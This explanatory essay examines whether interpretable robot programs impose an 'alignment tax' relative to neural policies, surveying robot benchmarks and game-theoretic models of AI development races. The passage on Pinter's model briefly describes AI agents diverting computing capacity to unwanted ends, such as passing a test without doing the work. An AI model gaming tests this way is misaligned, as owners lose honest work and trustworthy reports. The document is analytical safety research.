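# The performance cost of interpretable robot policies as a test of the alignment tax argument

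## Programmatic robot policies and the idea of an alignment tax

To stack a red cube on a green one, a robot needs a policy, which is a rule for turning observations (camera images, joint positions) into actions. A programmatic policy is code that a person can read, such as a list of rules or a small decision tree. A neural policy is stored in the learned weights of a neural network, often millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly. If the programmatic policy performs worse, its builder gives up performance for readability. Writers on AI safety call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up by building a safer AI system instead of a less safe one. A common argument is that competition eliminates developers who accept such a loss. In robot control, researchers can measure the loss by testing both kinds of policy on the same tasks.

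### One task, two policies

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, a set of tools for testing language models that write robot programs, print two short programs for the cube task. The same small language model wrote both, one before and one after a round of extra training. The earlier program looks up the positions of the two cubes, computes a point five centimetres above the green one, sends the arm there and opens the gripper. Anyone who goes through it line by line can see the fault: the gripper never closes on the red cube, so it arrives empty. The fixed five centimetres is a weakness too, since it suits only cubes of about that size. The later program also looks up the cubes' dimensions and computes the height at which to release the red cube as

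z_target = z_green + h_green/2 + h_red/2

where z_green is the height of the green cube's centre and the two h terms are the heights of the cubes. It then finds a grasp, closes the gripper, carries the cube over and lets go. On a real arm the model's programs stacked the cube in 3 of 25 trials before the extra training and in 19 of 25 after it.

A neural policy for the same job would today probably be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot motions. It has no line of code that puts grasping before placing. An engineer can look through its training demonstrations, watch the arm, run a hundred trials, or reword the instruction and see what changes. But if the gripper arrives empty, the engineer can't point to a missing step, and the usual remedy is more data and more training. Fu and colleagues, who are promoting the rival method,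 count this lack of interpretability among the VLA's main limitations. The complaint is older than their work. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes the same "black box" problem in learned robot control, but also shows that such policies can be partly interpreted, by extracting small decision trees from the responses inside a trained network. The networks it studied were far smaller than a VLA.

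### Three meanings of "programmatic"

Researchers use "programmatic" for at least three arrangements, and they leave very different amounts for a person to read.

In the strictest use, the whole policy is a short text in a restricted form. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) presents LEAPS, a system that composes policies in a small programming language. In its developers' tests, people who knew only basic programming could diagnose flawed LEAPS policies and edit them to perform better. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a similar system that builds decision trees of 64 tests and exports them as Python code. In a user study on the video game Pong, participants found these policies easier to explain, trust and adjust than those of competing methods.

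People can inspect every step between a programmatic policy's input and its action as long as the text stays short, which sets a low limit on its complexity. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) notes that people can follow a decision tree only up to a certain complexity. In its test on a simulated lunar lander, deeper trees performed slightly better but were much harder to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies the idea to scheduling rather than robots, caps its programs at a depth of four. The number of inputs matters as well. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), fairly readable policies could manage Pong, with 20 input values, and a simulated running robot, with 17, but no policy in the comparison solved a game with 180. A camera image holds many thousands of values,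 so a robot that works from images needs another component to interpret them.

In code as policy, a language model writes the program that controls the robot, and learned components handle perception. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed a language model a few commands with matching code and then gave it new commands. For "stack the blocks in the empty bowl", the model wrote a program that looks up the names of the bowl and the blocks, puts them in a list and passes the list to a stacking function that did not exist yet. The system detects undefined functions and prompts the model to write them, in this case as a loop that puts each object on the one before it. To pick and place each object, the loop calls a primitive, a ready-made function whose code is not part of the program. The primitive that Liang and colleagues name as an example, CLIPort, is itself a trained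 neural network.

A person can read the order of the steps in such a program, the arithmetic and the conditions under which each step runs, but not why a primitive returned a particular answer. Fu and colleagues describe a run in which a grasp-finding function proposed a point near the robot's own base, more than 60 centimetres from the red cube it was meant to grasp. The program called its steps in a sensible order and the log showed the bad number, but nothing in the code could explain it. The language model's next attempt worked around the error with a readable check that used the cube's own position if the proposed grasp was within 20 centimetres of the base.

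How much stays hidden depends on the size of the primitives. With large ones, a program can be a few lines long, but most of its content is defined elsewhere. Small ones, such as "outline the object that matches this phrase" or "solve for the joint angles", show more of what the robot does, but they make the program longer, which also makes it harder to read. Fu and colleagues print one routine of about a hundred lines, many of them camera geometry, that checks whether the robot has lifted a red cube and tries again if it hasn't.

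In its loosest use, the word covers an agent in the loop, meaning a language model that chooses the next tool or motion while the robot is working. Fu and colleagues' CaP-Agent0 works in turns. It receives a description of the scene and writes a program, the robot runs it, a second model describes in words what has changed, and the agent writes the next program. On one humanoid robot, its tools include closing the gripper, driving forward one metre and asking another vision-language model a question, such as which of several outlined objects to pick up. The program can then branch on the answer, so a person can read the "if" statement, but a neural network decides whether its condition holds.

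An engineer can read the code CaP-Agent0 writes at each turn and has a complete record once the run ends. But the engineer can't review a finished program before the robot starts, because the code in later turns depends on what happens during the run and on the weights of the language model that responds. A LEAPS program fixes in advance what the robot will do in every situation its language can describe, whereas a CaP-Agent0 transcript covers only the situations that arose. A result about "programmatic" robots therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of system produced it.

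### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

According to Wiktionary, the earliest recorded use of *alignment tax* is in an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He called the gap a tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

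Yudkowsky had made a closely related argument in an essay that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. The essay, now the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* page, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project needs at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supports this with analogies, such as NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost a hundred times the usual amount per line, and offers no measurements of AI projects. One of the burdens he lists is close to the robot case: at some points in the system, the builders cannot use an enormous deep network because it would not be transparent enough. The page does not use the word "tax", and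 it is unclear whether Christiano had the essay in mind.

According to the entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, the alignment tax includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment requires no sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. For the cases in between, the entry gives Christiano's two responses, which are to pay the tax or to reduce it. In the EA Forum version, paying means persuading individual developers to accept the tax or helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it means advancing algorithms that people already know how to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. For example, a factory pays the tax if it accepts a slower robot because its staff can check the code,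 while a laboratory reduces the tax if it improves its code-writing models until the robot is no longer slower.

Studies of language models have found that alignment can either lower or raise performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tested how a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour affected models of different sizes on coding problems. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better, so the paper refers to "alignment taxes/bonuses". In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, not just the final answer, improved its mathematics. They consider this training safer and more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow, so they report a negative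 tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Recent work on language models often uses the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the "safety tax" as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data.

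### Kinds of tax and kinds of competitiveness

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, he roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. At OpenAI, this delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and around three by the time he wrote.

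Leike also proposed extra computation as a common unit for lost performance. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs at a lower level, Z′. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computation at the time of use to reach Z, the tax is T per cent. In his example, best-of-2, the aligned model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's single answer. It therefore uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100 per cent. This unit is useful because computation has a price, so a drop in a benchmark score can be converted into money.

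For robots the conversion works only in part. A chatbot can discard its worse answer, but a robot arm cannot undo a motion, so any choice between programs has to happen before the arm moves. In one setup, CaP-Agent0 does this by asking a language model for nine candidate programs at each turn and merging them into one. Writing the nine candidates takes 800 per cent more computation than a single request, not counting the merging. This extra computation would be the tax in Leike's sense only if it made the robot perform exactly as well as the less readable alternative. The robot also has to wait while the model writes.

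*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws similar distinctions from the competitor's side. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready before its rivals, or not much later. Kokotajlo adds that contests differ in which of these they reward. In a race that the first finisher wins outright, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer.

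A readable robot policy can do well on one of these scales and badly on another. Liang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf language model with no additional training, and CaP-Agent0 needs no task-specific training data, whereas a VLA often needs new demonstrations and retraining for a new robot or a changed environment. Once the language model and perception networks exist, a code-writing robot may well be ready before a VLA. But it may be slower, fail more often or cost more to run, and comparing only success rates would miss part of this tradeoff.

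### When an interpretability tax is an alignment tax

The robot comparisons measure something narrower, for which a separate name is useful. The interpretability tax is the part of performance, money or time that a developer gives up so that people can read how a system decides. For performance on a shared task it is a subtraction,

interpretability tax = P_neural − P_readable

where each P is the success rate of the best available policy of that kind. If the neural policy stacks the cube in 90 per cent of trials and the readable one in 80, the tax is ten percentage points. If the readable one does better, the tax is negative.

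That formula does not include safety, but a performance loss counts as an alignment tax only if it makes the system safer. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, makes this explicit by measuring the tax at a fixed safety level. One chooses a risk, a test for it and a tolerable failure rate, and the tax is the capability that a model loses in reaching that rate. The readability needed to meet such a target will vary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about neural networks, suggests that a guarantee about a critical system may need a far more exact explanation than monitoring or steering it does.

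Suppose the safety target for the cube-stacking arm is to hit a worker's hand in fewer than one run in a hundred thousand. The ten-point performance loss is an alignment tax only if the programmatic policy meets this target because it is readable, while the neural policy misses it. For instance, an engineer might have found the dangerous motion in the code and removed it. If both policies meet the target, or neither does, the developer has given up performance for readability without gaining any safety. If the neural policy could also meet the target with a simple emergency stop that lowers performance by one point, the alignment tax is one point, and the other nine are lost to make the program readable.

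## The argument that competition eliminates safer designs

Suppose a factory can buy either a robot arm that succeeds in 90 per cent of trials or one with an interpretable policy that succeeds in 80 per cent. If the arms differ in no other way, the factory has a reason to buy the first. According to the competition argument, this preference will drive interpretable arms out of the market, and any safety their interpretability provided will be lost. The argument depends on five premises.

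1. The safer design performs worse or costs more. The loss can take any of the forms Leike listed, including a late release.
2. Buyers reward performance and pay too little for safety, meaning less than the safety costs the maker.
3. Competition is intense enough for the difference to decide who survives. A monopolist, or a firm with a comfortable lead, can carry a tax for years.
4. The difference lasts long enough to matter. A readable arm that trails by ten points this year and by none next year may lose some orders without ruining its maker.
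5. No law, liability or agreement changes the payoffs.

The argument holds unless at least one of these premises is false. Hybrids, in which a readable part and a learned part share control of one machine, make premise 1 false if the learned part supplies the missing performance. A niche makes premise 2 false if its buyers pay for readability, and premise 3 false if the stronger rivals don't compete there. Technical progress makes premise 4 false, and regulation makes premise 5 false. Even when a premise is false, the safer design isn't guaranteed to survive, since a product can fail for many other reasons.

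Premise 2 can hold even if buyers care about safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, report that scholars of law and economics generally accept that market forces give companies incentives to make products safe. Those incentives are stronger for a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. They may still be too weak, and product liability and safety regulation are meant to make up the difference by informing buyers, pushing firms to invest more in safety and compensating people who get hurt. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the incentives are.

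### What a performance gap does to sales

A small calculation shows how much depends on those amounts. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real market. Suppose the two arms cost the same and buyers compare their success rates. Economists often model such choices with logit demand, in which the better product attracts more buyers but not all of them, because buyers also differ in ways the model leaves out. The readable arm's share of buyers is then

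readable share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − v)))

where g is the performance gap in percentage points, v is the number of points a buyer would give up to have a readable arm, and k is the buyers' sensitivity to each point.

If the performance gap is 10 points and buyers place no value on readability, the readable product keeps 27 per cent of buyers at a sensitivity of 0.1 per point, but less than 1 per cent at 0.5. The tax is the same in both cases, so its size alone doesn't determine whether the readable product survives. If buyers value readability at 10 points, the readable product keeps half the market at either sensitivity. If engineers instead narrow the gap to 2 points, it keeps 27 per cent even among the more sensitive buyers who value only performance.

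A minority with strong preferences can support a product that the typical buyer would reject, so looking only at the average preference can understate the product's market share. Suppose that a tenth of buyers value readability at 30 points and the rest at zero. At a sensitivity of 0.5, nearly all of that tenth buy the readable arm, giving it about 11 per cent of the market. If every buyer instead valued readability at the average of 3 points, its share would be about 3 per cent.

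The formula gives market shares but doesn't determine whether a maker can survive on 11 or 27 per cent of buyers. That depends on the maker's fixed costs and on whether the market leader can use its extra revenue to widen the gap, which the calculation leaves out.

### Races for a single prize

Most of the formal support for the argument comes from models of races between AI developers rather than models of ordinary sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between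 teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is ε·se/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

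s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity brings the two teams to full safety.

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. At maximum enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of 0.2. This is premise 3 in its simplest form: a leader can bear a tax only up to the size of its lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams are always safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities. Their model has no customers and its safety tax never shrinks, so it assumes premises 2 and 4. Every team in the model stays in the race and becomes less careful, which is a different process from buyers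 eliminating a careful team by abandoning its product.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the size of the tax an explicit parameter. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance p = B·X_p^β

safety s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computation used for performance and safety, A and B are constants, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponent θ is the safety tax. When it is high, every gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. Multiplying both amounts of computation by some factor multiplies s by that factor to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that quadruples both amounts lowers s by about 29 per cent. If θ is 0.5, s rises by about 41 per cent. This leads to their first result, that among identical competitors, more expensive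 computation makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome as likely as one wants, because rivals can no longer keep up and the subsidised developer can spend on safety. A small subsidy can make matters worse. The tax is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how close the race is. They add that θ may be low or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

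### The SAFE/UNSAFE game

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reduces each developer's decision to two options. In every round, two firms share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A firm that plays SAFE pays c for precautions and moves at speed 1. A firm that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a firm earns the following in one round.

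| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays SAFE | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Firm plays UNSAFE | 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

UNSAFE pays better whatever the rival does. Two unsafe firms also earn more than two safe ones, so competition has not yet left the firms worse off. A disaster that wipes out an unsafe firm's gain with probability p would multiply the bottom row by 1 − p. SAFE then becomes the better reply to a safe rival when 1 > 2.4(1 − p), which happens above p = 0.58, and to an unsafe rival when 0.6 > 2(1 − p), which happens above p = 0.70.

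Above p = 0.50, two safe firms are better off than two unsafe ones. But between 0.50 and 0.58, each firm still does better by cutting corners, which is the trap that the competition argument describes. Between 0.58 and 0.70, a firm does best by copying its rival, so either safe or unsafe behavior can persist. If the cost of precautions (the tax) falls from 1 to 0.2, the thresholds above which SAFE is the better reply fall from 0.58 and 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.30.

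That is a one-round simplification. In the full game, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*, the firms also race for a final prize. A prize of 10,000 that takes 100 rounds to reach is worth 100 a round, so the sales in the table hardly matter. Two safe firms finish together and get 50 a round each. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and get 75 each, if no disaster happens. An unsafe firm racing a safe one gets the whole prize, worth 150 a round. Two safe firms are therefore better off than two unsafe ones when 50 is greater than 75(1 − p), which is true when p, the risk of disaster, is above 0.33.

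Firms in this game imitate whoever is doing well, so the outcome depends on which strategy earns more against an even mix of rivals. SAFE earns more when 50 + 0 is greater than (150 + 75)(1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, imitation leads firms to cut corners even though they would all be better off taking precautions. By the same standard, the one-round game has a dilemma only when p is between 0.50 and 0.64, so the large prize makes the range much wider. Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race, because a firm that starts out safe and then copies its rival has fallen too far behind by the time it reacts.

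In long races, however, where the prize is remote and firms depend on what they earn each round, Han and colleagues found that safe and reciprocating firms outperformed unsafe ones at a disaster risk of 0.6. At low risks, they recommend encouraging firms to take more chances. The market for robot controllers resembles a long race more than a short one, because vendors sell robot arms year after year and no sale ends the contest. The short-race version of the model, which gives the competition argument its strongest support, is therefore the worst fit for robots.

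Buyers' reactions can also allow safe and unsafe firms to coexist. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the game in which buyers may discover that a firm has skipped precautions and refuse its product for that round. If the chance of discovery is one half, and disasters and the prize are left out, UNSAFE earns slightly more than SAFE against a safe rival (1.2 versus 1) but less against an unsafe one (1.5 versus 1.8), because the safe firm sometimes gets the whole market. When one firm is safe and the other unsafe, neither gains by switching. The paper's simulations of the full game also varied which firms compete with each other. Unsafe development became much less common when a few firms had many competitors and most had few, but placing firms on a regular grid made almost no difference.

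### Who bears the loss, and who shares the prize

In the SAFE/UNSAFE game, a disaster ruins only the firm that caused it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike, and finds that its size then doesn't affect the decision to deploy. The payoffs in the table above can illustrate why. If the rival plays UNSAFE and a disaster would ruin both firms whatever the other firm does, SAFE earns 0.6(1 − p) and UNSAFE earns 2(1 − p), so UNSAFE is better whenever p is below 1. The result assumes that a firm can't reduce the risk by holding back. If it can, it has some reason to slow down, though a weaker one than if it bore the whole loss.

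Tan's two remedies both work by denying premise 5. One is to make the firm that deploys an unsafe system privately liable, and the other is to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out prize-sharing in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. All the firms agree in advance that the winner will donate a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. This multiplies the enmity between them by

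(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d measures how bad the firms consider the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If they pledge half the prize and d is 0, enmity halves, which is enough to take the two-team example above from a safety level of 0.5 to full safety. If d is 1, the pledge changes nothing.

In a 2020 paper, Han and colleagues studied incentives that competitors apply to one another. Careful firms in their study can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to share knowledge with it, but doing so slows them down too. If the sanction is strong enough to halt the rival, safety prevails throughout the dilemma zone. But sanctions can also suppress innovation where the risk was worth taking. Han and colleagues did not find this problem with rewards for careful firms.

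### Evidence from 2026

All these models assume that people respond to payoffs in a particular way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play the game in pairs, each as a company, with the payoffs in the table. Choosing UNSAFE moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, and the company in front won a prize of 100. A winner who had chosen UNSAFE every time faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of losing everything, depending on the treatment, and a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

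The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. Participants did not choose UNSAFE significantly less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose UNSAFE after their opponent had done so, with odds a little under twice as high when the two were level and the participant had just played SAFE. Participants who were behind also chose UNSAFE more often than those who were ahead.

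The finding about opponents is better supported than the finding about race position, which is statistically significant at the usual threshold only when the analysis accounts for each participant's first move (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 otherwise). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. A disaster also harmed only the company that caused it. The experiment offers tentative support for premise 3, since participants in a race matched a rival's recklessness even when doing so was risky for them. It has no bearing on premise 2 because it included no buyers.

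*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. In the paper's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents, such as the chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. An agency that does so lowers its own costs and wins customers from the others. Because part of its gain is their loss, each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

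The provider may invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and doesn't collect the full value of the safety it supplies. Additional rivals can also reduce total safety investment by cutting the profits that fund it. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the product less useful, that the firms themselves pay for accidents and that no accident is catastrophic. The first assumption removes the performance loss in premise 1, and the second removes much of premise 2. The model therefore describes a market in which the competition argument's conditions don't hold, as is plausibly true for many everyday products, but it doesn't refute the argument.

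*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much of their computation to spend on making AI more capable. They also tend to take business from rivals, but they do so by being faster. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, under a logit formula like the one for the robot arms but with arrival dates in place of success rates. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. When the laboratories race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

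Gan measures competitive pressure as the reduction in accumulated hazard that a laboratory would require before accepting an extra month of delay. Three laboratories deciding together would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. A laboratory racing against the other two would require 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize and only 0.005 from ignoring the harm to its rivals. The required reduction rises with the number of laboratories, and restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

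Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a forecasting group's worked example, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would use half their computation for capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that real laboratories race this hard. It does show that if they did, impatience and disregard for others would not be enough to explain it, and there would also have to be a strong reward for arriving first.

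*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), the other November paper, examines whether prices can restrain the AI systems themselves. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners don't want, such as passing a test without doing the work. Diversion leaves less AI doing useful work, so firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents are assumed to care partly about profit, they divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and that risk makes honest work less rewarding. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at low or high diversion.

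Pinter asked language models for plausible parameter values, and the central values give a single outcome with relatively little diversion. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, so it is a weak basis for optimism. The model also doesn't include a safer design losing customers to a less safe one, so it bears only indirectly on the competition argument. Its most relevant result concerns verification, which is what owners spend to keep their agents honest. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and cancel part of the benefit, but a small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off if it is coordinated. As in Gan's race, firms acting separately do not achieve the gain that coordination makes possible.

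### Three tests for a historical case

The models show that the premises can produce the conclusion, but whether they held in a particular market is a historical question. A transparent design that stayed in use for decades is a counterexample to the argument only if it passes three tests.

First, the transparent design must be known to have performed worse or been more expensive than its rivals. Otherwise, it had no alignment tax and survived because it was competitive. The best evidence is a comparison on the same task made at the time, because engineers looking back may exaggerate an old design's disadvantages.

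Second, an opaque rival must have been on sale. A neural controller that outperforms a readable one in a published experiment takes no customers from it until someone sells the neural one, with support, for the same job.

Third, buyers must have been free to switch. If a law banned the opaque product, the case shows that rules can protect a transparent design, but not what competition would have done without them. A factory may also keep a transparent controller because replacing it would stop the line for a month, but it would have kept an opaque one for the same reason.

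A case that fails any of these tests provides little evidence about the argument, even if the design disappeared. If a readable controller disappeared because its maker went bankrupt over another product, competition from opaque designs did not eliminate it.

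## How much performance readable robot programs give up

Premise 1 of the competition argument is that the safer design performs worse or costs more. For readable robot policies, test results published since 2018 range from a large performance loss to a clear gain. Results vary partly because "programmatic" is used in three senses, and the losses differ so much between them that a single average would mean very little.

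### Short programs in restricted languages

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural policy to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitated it. The search tries out variations on the current program, tunes their constants and keeps the variation whose actions come closest to the neural policy's. One program they found works the accelerator by

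acceleration = 3.97·(T − r) + 0.01·S + 48.79·(r_prev − r)

where r is the engine speed, r_prev is the reading before it, T is a target speed and S is the sum of the last five gaps between target and reading. T is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors, and a person can work out its response to any reading with a pocket calculator.

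Verma and colleagues acknowledged that their programs performed worse than the neural policies. On the two training tracks, the programs took 13 and 45 per cent longer per lap. But they completed laps on four tracks not used in training, where every neural policy crashed. This looked like a simple trade of speed for reliability.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs could handle new tracks because they drove slowly. The team trained neural policies with half the reward for speed and the same penalties for drifting sideways or leaving the centre line. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and the percentage of these cautious policies that completed the new track.

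| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Most of the cautious networks handled the new tracks, so the programs' advantage there did not come only from being programs. However, only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete G-Track-1 at all, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. The four that learned Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, by between 2 and 17 per cent. The 13 that learned G-Track-1 were slower than the program everywhere and sometimes failed on the new tracks. When both drivers are cautious, then, the tax on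 using a program is positive in the Aalborg group and negative in the G-Track-1 group.

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined LEAPS, whose programs steer a small agent around a grid and can check only simple facts, such as whether the square ahead is clear. When the grid grew to 100 by 100 squares, a network given the whole grid scored almost zero on all five tasks. A simpler network given the same limited information as the programs got perfect scores on four of the five, and LEAPS did so on two. Part of the apparent benefit of using programs had therefore come from restricting their input.

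*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* is the widest comparison of small policies, with about 40,000 trained to copy larger neural networks. The small policies were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and very small networks. To score readability without human readers, the researchers wrote each policy out as plain Python, one operation at a time, and measured its running time and size. The best combination of performance and readability was a small network for a simulated lunar lander and a decision tree for Pong. Only policies above a certain level of readability could solve Pong. On simple control tasks the small policies almost always matched the networks they copied, but on simulated walking robots and Atari games they fell short on average.

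Some of the loss arises in training. Many methods start with a weighted blend of possible programs because a blend, unlike a single program, can be improved in small steps. At the end they keep only the most heavily weighted choices. *DiPRL* (2026) shows that performance can drop at this point and that further tuning may not restore it. It adds a penalty on undecided weights, which pushes the blend towards a single program while training can still adjust the constants. A poor score for a programmatic policy may therefore reflect the final conversion to a single program rather than the limits of readable programs.

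### Programs written before the robot starts

Restricted languages have rarely been used to grasp and carry objects using camera images. Code as policy has been used for this, and its performance depends heavily on who writes the program.

Fu and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for seven simulated robot tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials for each task and setting. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts for the same tasks with the same primitives. After debugging, their scripts succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials on average. The models had to submit a program without running it first, and none matched the human success rate. The models' success rates also fell steadily as the researchers replaced large, ready-made primitives with small ones.

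That comparison is between two readable programs, one debugged and the other a first draft. No neural policy attempted the seven tasks, so their results can't measure an interpretability tax. They do show that treating a language model's first draft as the best readable policy would overstate the tax. Extra training narrows the gap between the programs. On a real arm, the human script stacked the cube in 21 of 25 trials, only two more than the small model's programs did after extra training.

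*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a more direct comparison. The researchers gave language models three small simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving a hopping robot forward and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Each model either wrote a Python controller or designed and trained its own neural policy, with an hour and a half for training. Nearly all the models did worse with the policies they trained than with the controllers they wrote. The exception was the pinball task, where GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

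That is a negative tax, but only for a language model working under a time limit. A specialist with more time could presumably train better networks, and the tax depends on the best network available. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, no model got the robot to its feet by any method, so we can't use that result to measure the tax. Berman and colleagues conclude that current language models can't control a humanoid without a pretrained neural policy that controls the joints, so whole-body balance is one task where a program that a model writes from scratch is far behind such a policy.

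### Language models that decide during the run

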